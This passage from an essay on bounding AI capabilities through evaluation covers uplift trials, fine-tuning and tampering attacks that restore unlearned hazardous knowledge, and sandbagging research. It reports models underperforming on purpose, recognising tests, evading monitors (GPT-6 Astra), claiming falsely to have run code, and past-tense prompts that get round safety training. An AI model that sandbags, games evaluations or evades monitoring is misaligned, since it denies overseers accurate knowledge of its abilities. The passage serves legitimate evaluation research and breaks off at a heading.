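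There were signs of a benefit in the individual tasks and steps. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a novice with a language model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a "typical" task of this kind as a novice without one. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that contains the true ratio with 95 per cent probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the main outcome has the same upper end by coincidence.) For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

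### What the upper limit covers

The figure of 2.62 is an upper limit on how much mid-2025 language models increased an average novice's chance of success compared with the internet alone, not on the chance itself. Four of the 77 novices with these models completed the core tasks, which puts a 95 per cent upper limit of about 11.5 per cent on the success rate of similar novices with the same models. Nine of the trial's 153 novices did so overall, which shows that some novices can complete the tasks.

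The conditions differed from those of a real attempt in both directions:

| Easier than reality | Harder than reality |
|---|---|
| The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials | Participants worked only in four-hour sessions and could not study the subject in between |
| The steps were separate tasks, and some were simplified | They could not ask other people for help |
| The models had no safety classifiers | They had four hours of training in using language models |

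Hong and colleagues therefore caution against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone. But someone working full time with a skilled friend might do better than the participants did.

The advantage of an easy proxy doesn't carry over to measuring uplift, the improvement a model makes to people's performance. If half of the people without a model succeed at a task, no model can more than double the success rate. On one task in the trial, 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio between the two groups' success rates could not have been above 1.8. On very hard tasks, almost nobody in either group succeeds, so researchers can't measure the ratio precisely. An evaluator who wants to set an upper bound on uplift needs tasks that a moderate share of people can do unaided.

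The limit also doesn't apply to experts. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and knows what to ask next, whereas a novice may follow bad advice without noticing. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason their result differs from studies in which AI systems sped up trained researchers' work. Righetti writes in the METR post that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

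Even for novices, the trial measured what people got from the models, not the most they could have got. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But on the one task where the researchers could check, heavier users did no better than lighter ones, so using the models more may not have helped. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", or of what novices could do with extra tools built on top of the models.

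### Other tasks and newer models

Models from the same period produced a very different result on tasks that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also been tested on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

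The models on their own often scored even higher than the novices who worked with them. In those cases, a novice who simply copied the model's answer would have scored higher than one who worked with it, so the participants' average was below what they could have achieved. Uplift trials should therefore also test the model alone where the task allows it.

Whether the laboratory trial or the computer study is the better proxy depends on what limits the attacker. The computer study overstates the danger if the attacker lacks hands-on laboratory skill, while the trial understates it if the attacker has a trained accomplice or can send the work to an automated laboratory.

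UK government tests give a less reassuring picture of physical work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could first write accurate protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments) in late 2024, and such protocols have since proved feasible in a laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI's internal studies also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. That finding is a lower bound on what novices can do with a model, while the trial compared the average results of two groups, so the two are consistent. Four people with models also completed the core tasks in the trial.

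In a more recent paper, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe tests of a pre-release model at Amazon. People with a little relevant education wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, either with the model or with an ordinary search engine. Another group wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the instructions as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks.

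This evidence is newer, but the test is a more distant proxy for the real task. The organisers chose the weapon and the target, nobody carried out any step, and graders estimated the chances of success. The study didn't confirm an uplift in the other three domains, but that doesn't set an upper bound there unless the study was large enough to detect any uplift that would matter.

For physical work, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still relies on the trial with mid-2025 models. Such trials are slow. Righetti says this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Medicine has similar delays. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint.

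In the METR post, Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. He limits this to releases that a developer can reverse, which excludes models with published weights. The developer must be able to tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected.

A larger effect in a future trial would still not mean a proportional increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

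### Why crash tests work

Product tests in other fields are artificial too, yet regulators rely on them. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that these tests work because a causal theory connects them to untested conditions. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because it decelerates less and, by Newton's second law, the force is smaller. In drug trials, theory identifies the traits that matter, such as body weight, so researchers can choose participants who resemble future patients in those traits.

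They think deep learning has no such theory. Training adjusts billions of weights to exploit any correlation that helps, and nobody can reliably tell which features of a question the answer depends on. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of requests in which all the dangerous ones happen to contain the word "help". A toy that refuses whenever it detects that word would get a perfect score, but it might still give a child bomb-making instructions if the child asked without using the word.

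The toy example is about refusals, but claims of inability have a similar problem. A crash test can support a bound because speed puts similar crashes in order of severity. To support a bound, an AI evaluation would need an order of difficulty in which a model that fails at one task also fails at every harder one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped produce, describes AI capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Task length provides a rough order, but METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length.

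Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world. Many benchmarks don't measure the skill they are meant to measure, and multiple-choice questions often allow shortcuts. Good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study, models fine-tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, although their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Testers also can't foresee every way people will use a model. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training.

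Shortcuts in a test task inflate scores, so failing despite them is stronger evidence that the model can't do the real task. Unforeseen uses, however, weaken an upper bound, because any of them could let the model succeed at the real task in a way the proxy didn't test.

A causal theory would also let evaluators predict how a result changes with the test's format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that safety scores can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and that results in one format don't predict the size of the difference. These scores measure safe behaviour, but nobody has shown that capability scores are more predictable.

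Still, evaluators can sometimes generalise from test results without a theory of how the model works. If they test it on a random sample of questions, they can use the results to predict how well it would do on similar questions, but not on questions that an attacker picks.

Evaluators may also understand the task better than they understand the model. For example, no model can help someone reach a computer over the internet if that computer isn't connected to any network. An attacker would have to get physical access or persuade someone who has it, so failure at both would be good evidence that the attack would fail. But nobody has a comparable list of necessary steps for finding an unknown flaw in a large program.

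## What does fine-tuning add to the evidence?

A model that fails a proxy task may pass after some training on similar tasks. Most of the scores discussed so far came from models that the evaluators had not fine-tuned, so they are weak evidence about what an attacker who can fine-tune could get a model to do. Fine-tuning is also useful to evaluators when the attacker can't do it, because it is a more systematic way to look for a hidden skill than trying one prompt after another.

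### Training as elicitation

In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators collect demonstrations, which are good answers to a set of tasks, and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Supervised fine-tuning needs good answers, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge answers, which is often easier than writing them. A program can check whether an exploit opened a system even if nobody on the test team could have written the exploit. But reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce until the model succeeds, at least in part. If a model solves a task once in a million attempts and gets no credit for near misses, a training run with 32,000 attempts has only about a 3 per cent chance of including a success. So if the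 score never rises, the reason may be that the model never found a right answer, even though it could have learned the skill.

### Password-locked models

Researchers can measure how well training recovers a hidden skill only if they know the model has that skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built suitable models by training them to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Anyone without the password would see only the weak answers.

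Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. Because they knew the models' scores with the password, they could calculate how much of the elicitation gap each method closed, which evaluators normally can't do. Most of the locked models had about 7 billion weights. The tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions and explaining the mistake in a faulty program.

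On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The exam questions, which were answered with a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a letter contains much less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject within the mathematics problems also recovered performance on the others, and this usually worked even when each subject had its own password.

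Recovery failed or fell short in several conditions:

- With demonstrations from a mediocre model, the locked model did better than its teacher but often remained far below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations it saw.
- On the task of explaining mistakes, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well.
- Demonstrations from a subject in which the model had never learned to underperform were not very effective.
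- Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill at programming and at explaining mistakes, but did worse on mathematics, where the imitated model was so poor that the locked one rarely produced a right answer. It failed when the locked model had learned to output random text.

The result with mediocre demonstrations bears on Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw. The problem will grow as models overtake people at more tasks, because nobody will be able to write demonstrations as good as the model's best work on those tasks.

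A password lock may also be easier to undo than a natural failure to show a skill, because the researchers deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the model. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards. A password-locked model also does nothing to resist retraining, whereas a scheming model might.

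Even a perfect recovery would cover only skills that some prompt could bring out, because the password is part of a prompt. The experiment can't show what the model would gain from a browser, a debugger or a scaffold, or what new skills it could learn from a large training run.

### Tampering with the weights

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. This produced 64 versions, and they added a published model that had also undergone unlearning. They then tried to recover the knowledge from these 65 models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering (changing a model's weights or internal signals).

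The measure was accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. These are the results for the original model and the best version from four of the methods:

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
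| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that Representation Rerouting had removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning restored nearly all of it within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted fine-tuning better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model had trouble writing fluent text.

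Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering with a model, such as by fine-tuning it, could help bound what users can do with prompts alone. Nobody can search all prompts, since there are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Fine-tuning might still provide a bound if it always recovers at least as much as the best prompt. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. As a harder test, AISI team members ran a prompt attack they kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

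This is useful evidence for the elicitation premise, but the five exceptions are about 8 per cent of the models, so an evaluator would still need a safety margin. All 65 models came from one small base model, and nobody knows how well the pattern holds for long tasks with tools. Che and colleagues infer that tampering can expose failures that prompts miss. They support this by citing *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), which also evaluates elicitation methods on password-locked models.

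Developers have not always run such tests before publishing a model's weights. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not report any tampering attacks in its pre-release safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3. *TamperBench* (2026) gives evaluators a common set of attacks and defences for such testing. It measures general ability as well as harmful answers after each attack, so evaluators can see whether the attack damaged the model's skills.

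### Revealing a skill or teaching it

In the unlearning experiments, the attacked models ended up at about the original model's level, which suggests that training recovered knowledge they already had. Usually there is no original model to compare with. If a model fails a task, trains on 50,000 examples and then succeeds, the training may have revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one.

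Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new capabilities. Some infer that it only concentrates on answers the model could already give, because models trained this way succeed more often on one attempt but solve fewer problems over many attempts. Wang and colleagues argue that it can produce new capabilities. They trained models only on single steps in four invented systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. The trained models could solve some problems that they had failed in every sample before training. Their success rates on the longer problems also correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

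Both sides could accept this result, because the model already had the skills for each step but was newly able to chain them reliably. The result matters for an upper bound because an attacker might train a model on harmless steps and end up with one that can combine them into a dangerous task. Wang and colleagues also found that training for the best average score made the models worse at some problems. Evaluators should therefore test both the original and the fine-tuned model, and keep the higher score on each task.

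Some gains are easier to classify because they involve no training. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the internal signals of a small model with those of its further-trained version, converted the difference to fit a larger model, and added it while the larger model was running. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model, on a set of mathematics problems from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for the developer's own further-trained version. The method worked best where the larger model had already learned much of the skill in its first round of training. Evaluators who treat a fine-tuned score as the maximum could therefore underestimate a model, since here a method that involved no training raised accuracy more than extensive training did.

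### Counting the bits that training adds

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model learned during supervised fine-tuning. The idea is that a model needs very little information to start using a skill it already has, and much more to acquire one it lacks.

If a model gives the right answer a probability p, its loss on that question is −log₂ p bits. A model that gives the right answer a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 1 bit, and one that guesses evenly among four options has a loss of 2 bits. The loss is also the length of the message needed to send the answer to somebody who has the same model, so less probable answers need longer messages.

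The calculation has three steps:

1. Go through the n training examples in order. Before the model trains on example i, record its loss ℓᵢ on that example. Add up these losses.
2. Finish the training, then measure the average loss L on new examples of the same kind. Multiply it by n. This is what n examples would cost with the finished model.
3. Subtract the second total from the first.

The result is the excess description length:

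EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, so each has a loss of 2 bits. After training on 100 examples, both have a loss of 0.2 bits on new questions, which means they give the right answer a probability of about 87 per cent. An evaluator who looked only at the scores before and after training would see no difference between them.

Model A learns almost at once. Its losses are 2 bits on the first example, 1 on the second, 0.5 on the third and 0.2 on each of the other 97, which add up to 22.9 bits. The finished model would need 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits, so the EDL is 2.9 bits. Model B improves steadily, and its loss falls in a straight line from 2 bits to 0.2 over the 100 examples. Its losses average 1.1 bits and add up to 110, so its EDL is 110 − 20 = 90 bits. Model B absorbed about 31 times as much information to reach the same score, which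 suggests that fine-tuning taught it a new ability rather than eliciting one it already had, as it seems to have done with Model A.

Memorising the training examples adds almost nothing to the EDL. If the right answers are random, the model can memorise them, but its loss on new questions stays at 2 bits. The two totals are then about equal, so the EDL is close to zero.

The 2.9 bits can have such a large effect because they only have to identify a skill the model already has. One answer to a four-option question contains at most 2 bits, but that may be enough to show the model which skill to use.

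Donoway and colleagues also expect elicitation and teaching to look different as the training set grows. In elicitation, each further example adds less than the one before, whereas in teaching the amount absorbed per example may rise at first, because the model can't generalise until it has seen all the parts of the skill. If a skill has 50 parts and each example shows one of them at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all.

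They report experiments that support this. In one, they first taught a model multiplication in a different notation and then trained it on the target task. The information needed for the target task fell by a factor of 10 to 100, as one would expect if the first round of training had taught the ability and the second only had to elicit it. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and to tasks such as arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large share of a model's maximum performance.

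The EDL has limits as evidence for an upper bound. It covers supervised fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning. A model may also learn the format of the answers from its first examples, which can look like progress on the task, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answers themselves. Most importantly, the EDL depends on the training method. A low value is good evidence that a skill was easy to elicit, but a high value shows only that this method needed a lot of information, and an attacker with a better method might need less.

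### Training only a few weights

Evaluators can also limit how much a model can learn by letting training change only a small number of its weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives. Changing thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovers 95 per cent of that improvement.

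At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, roughly the amount of text in two lines of print. That is too little to contain a course in mathematics, so most of the recovered skill must already have been in the model. Ten thousand weights hold 20,000 bytes, or about ten pages of text, so training that many could teach the model a little.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a similar restriction to find out whether a model already has an unwanted behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. They train the model on open examples of the behaviour, but let the training change only a fraction p of the adjustable weights, usually between 3 and 25 per cent. Then they calculate

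R = (behaviour score when training a fraction p) / (behaviour score when training all the adjustable weights).

If the model already has the behaviour, R should be high even for a small p. If it doesn't, the restricted training should have much less effect. The fraction has to be in the right range, because with too few weights no model learns anything, and with too many every model learns the behaviour.

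Kane and colleagues built five models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or laziness, and a matching control for each. Ten prompt attacks failed to distinguish the models from their controls, but training 5 per cent of the weights distinguished them for all five behaviours. Kane and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier large search had found prompts that set off this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With p at 5 per cent, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

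Any modern language model could produce these behaviours if it were inclined to, but it may lack a skill such as finding software flaws altogether. Kane and colleagues did not test whether the method separates hidden skills from missing ones, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also needs a control model or a control behaviour to show what a low R looks like. For now, it is a promising way to study inclinations, but it helps only indirectly in bounding capabilities.

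### What a taught skill means for different attackers

A skill that evaluators taught the model still counts towards the success rate C if the attacker has the budget and access to teach it too.

Take again the invented model whose best score is 22 per cent without training, on a task that becomes dangerous at 50 per cent. Suppose the evaluators spend $2 million on fine-tuning it. The score they get afterwards means different things for a customer who can only write prompts and for a criminal group that has the weights and the same $2 million:

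| Score after fine-tuning | Customer with prompts only | Group with the weights and $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Unclear, because the training may have taught skills that no prompt could bring out | Dangerous, because the group could do the same |
| 40% | Below the danger level, if no prompt brings out more than the training did | Below the danger level only if the group would not train the model better |

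If much of the gain came from teaching the model a new skill, a score of 60 per cent overestimates what the customer could get from the model. A developer who relied on that score might restrict a product that its customers could not misuse. The criminal group could achieve at least 60 per cent, whether the training revealed the skill or taught it.

Recording the score throughout fine-tuning gives evaluators a better estimate of what a weak attacker could achieve. If the score reaches 55 per cent after ten examples, the skill was probably easy to elicit, and a clever prompt might be enough. If the score stays near 22 per cent until the model has seen thousands of expert answers, the customer is unlikely to elicit the skill with prompts. An attacker who can collect 200 examples falls between these two cases, and evaluators can test that case directly by stopping the training at 200.

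This distinction between attackers lasts only while the fine-tuned model stays private. Once a developer publishes the weights, a skilled group can fine-tune the model and post the result online, where a beginner can download it for free even if the training run cost $2 million.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that these figures apply only to the released version, which an attacker can change. They therefore fine-tuned the model themselves to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed a well-funded attacker, so they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few attackers could match.

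The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser to answer questions from public and internal sets. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because the model had fallen furthest short of human experts on this task in early tests. For cyber security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

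The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High" capability. High is the level at which OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, it means that a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The argument was that if the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was also below High.

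In biology, training made a large difference. On one set of written questions, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts, who scored about 20 per cent. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned version was one point better than o3 on one and worse on the other three. It did not match experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with browsing.

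In cyber security, training barely helped. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several attempts added no more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not help by removing refusals. The fine-tuned model made no attempt to use the browser 74 per cent of the time.

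Repeated attempts might get round this. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional set if given 367 attempts per challenge. They thought a well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also asked whether the release would noticeably advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. These findings informed its decision to publish the weights.

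The study is a good example of choosing a strong bounding adversary, though its training system is more convincing than its scaffolds. Wallace and colleagues used basic scaffolds and acknowledge that more elaborate designs, specialised software or a combination of several models could improve performance. Scaffolds and harnesses have since produced some of the largest gains on record, and a good scaffold might prevent the failures at managing time and using tools. The training data was also fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and an attacker might restore some of the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

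The conclusion also depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below the High threshold in biology. Comparing against o3 set a demanding standard, since it had already beaten most expert virologists at troubleshooting. Weeks before the study appeared, OpenAI had begun to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The gap between o3 and the threshold may therefore have been small, leaving little margin for any capability the fine-tuning missed.

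The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. This error makes the assessment of a single release more cautious. But they warn developers not to rely on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases could each add little and together take open models past the danger level. If every new model scored 3 points more than the best one before it, ten releases would add 30 points, even though each developer could truthfully report that its own model had added little.

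## What if the model does not do its best?

Evaluators can see when a model refuses, so OpenAI's researchers could tell when they had trained the refusals out of gpt-oss. A deliberately weak answer is harder to spot because it looks like a real inability. If a model gives such answers, the assumption that it did its best in the test is false, and more trials would only measure its lowered success rate more precisely.

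### Four reasons for a poor answer

A model might perform below its best for several reasons, and Clymer's article covers all but the first of these:

- Refusal: the model openly declines the task.
- Aversion to harm: the model attempts the task but does it badly, because its training has made it avoid causing harm.
- Imitation of people: models learn from human writing, so they may do a task as a person would even when they could do it better. Asked to fool a detector that reads its internal signals, a model might write what a human would say to such a request, without working out how to do it.
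- Sandbagging: the model underperforms on purpose, for instance because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it.

Training a helpful-only model removes refusals almost by definition. Clymer expects it to remove other habits too if they are "unconcentrated", meaning that the model would also show them during that training. Aversion to harm probably meets this condition if the training includes some dangerous tasks. Imitation is less likely to be removed, because people often write or grade the training answers and may reward human-like work. Sandbagging is the most likely to survive, because a model could limit it to the few tasks that matter most, which the training might never include.

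Taylor, Black and others (2025) support this last point in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, with an experiment on models that their colleagues had deliberately trained to underperform on certain tests. Training these models not to refuse did not restore their performance. The researchers also warn that training against open refusals alone could teach a model to underperform quietly instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists helpful-only versions as one way to make tests underestimate models less, but still describes current tests as insufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

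Clymer describes two ways to get a bound even though the model might be sandbagging. A developer can argue that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging, in which case prompting a helpful-only version is enough. Or the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and argue that this would remove any sandbagging.

### Arguing that the model is not sandbagging

Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging. The first is evidence that the model can't come up with the idea of sandbagging. If a prison warden asked a prisoner to try to escape, to see how clever he was, most people would understand why the prisoner might not try very hard. A model that can't work this out is unlikely to sandbag.

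The second is that scores rise with model size as expected. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* proposes testing models at regular intervals of general capability, so that an unexpected drop or plateau stands out. This requires that the models be comparable and that the skill improve predictably, but some skills seem to appear abruptly.

The third is an ordinary pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Models usually do worse on harder questions, so a model that fails easy ones and passes hard ones looks suspicious. Clymer thinks a sandbagging model that underperforms on a few tasks will show a noticeable gap, and that if it underperforms on many, engineers trying to improve it will probably train it to stop. But this only helps when people know what scores to expect. Nobody knows how good a given model should be at fooling a detector of its own internal signals, so a low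 score on that task wouldn't surprise anyone.

It is no longer safe to assume that models can barely reason their way to sandbagging, which was Clymer's view when he wrote the article. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so without instructions.

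An argument from inability can also be circular. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* points out that a developer can't use this argument when the test measures a skill that sandbagging requires. For example, if a model fails a test of strategic deception, the developer can't cite that failure as proof that the model was too poor at deception to fail on purpose.

### Can models recognise a test?

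A model that holds back only in tests has to recognise them, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They showed a model a record and asked it up to five questions about whether the conversation was a test. The record's score was the share of answers in which the model said it was a test.

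They report the results as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than its older ones. In an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, though on different records.

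These measurements also have an elicitation gap. Using one fixed set of questions for every model, instead of choosing the best set for each, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how well a model would recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes that the model answers honestly, but nobody has tested that, and a model could sandbag on this benchmark too by hiding its awareness.

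Some models also mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such mentions rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does this significantly more often than earlier models. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these rates are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests.

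Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly distinguishes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Even so, recognition alone can make a test unusable. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

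More realistic tests may not stop a model from holding back. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2023 that a cautious model could assume it was being tested until it saw something no tester could fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. But a model this cautious would also hold back with nearly all its real users, including criminals.

Sandbagging matters less when an evaluation is meant to bound what human attackers could do with a model than when it is meant to bound what the model would do on its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that if attackers are no better than evaluators at getting a model to perform, the evaluators' result should still be accurate for those attackers. This fails if the model can tell the two groups apart and holds back only with the evaluators. The result is also little reassurance about what the model would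 do for its own purposes, since it could then use its full ability whenever it chose.

### Catching a model that holds back

To detect sandbagging directly, an evaluator has to compare a model's performance with its true capability, which may be unknown, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers give a model a harmless task, sometimes with a note claiming that the task is a dangerous-capability evaluation. The model's performance without the note serves as the baseline. This is harder with an obviously dangerous task, because removing the note wouldn't disguise the danger.

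Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether sandbagging could be detected, using a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two were password-locked to underperform on some tests. The other three did their best, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

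The blue team spent 160 person-hours using transcripts, prompts and detectors that read the models' internal signals, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. The detectors worked better than reading transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the honest models' odd behavior also triggered them. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

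The game had only one blue team and a handful of models, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate. The red team trained the sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that does reason in writing might be easier to catch. Anthropic has looked for such signs in Claude Mythos Preview. According to the online summary *Sandbagging*, another Claude model graded 1,000 evaluation transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes and similar behaviour. Of these, 597 came from a helpful-only version working on biology tasks.

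A review like this becomes less informative as models get better at controlling what they write. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Transformer, if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions.

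### Training the sandbagging away

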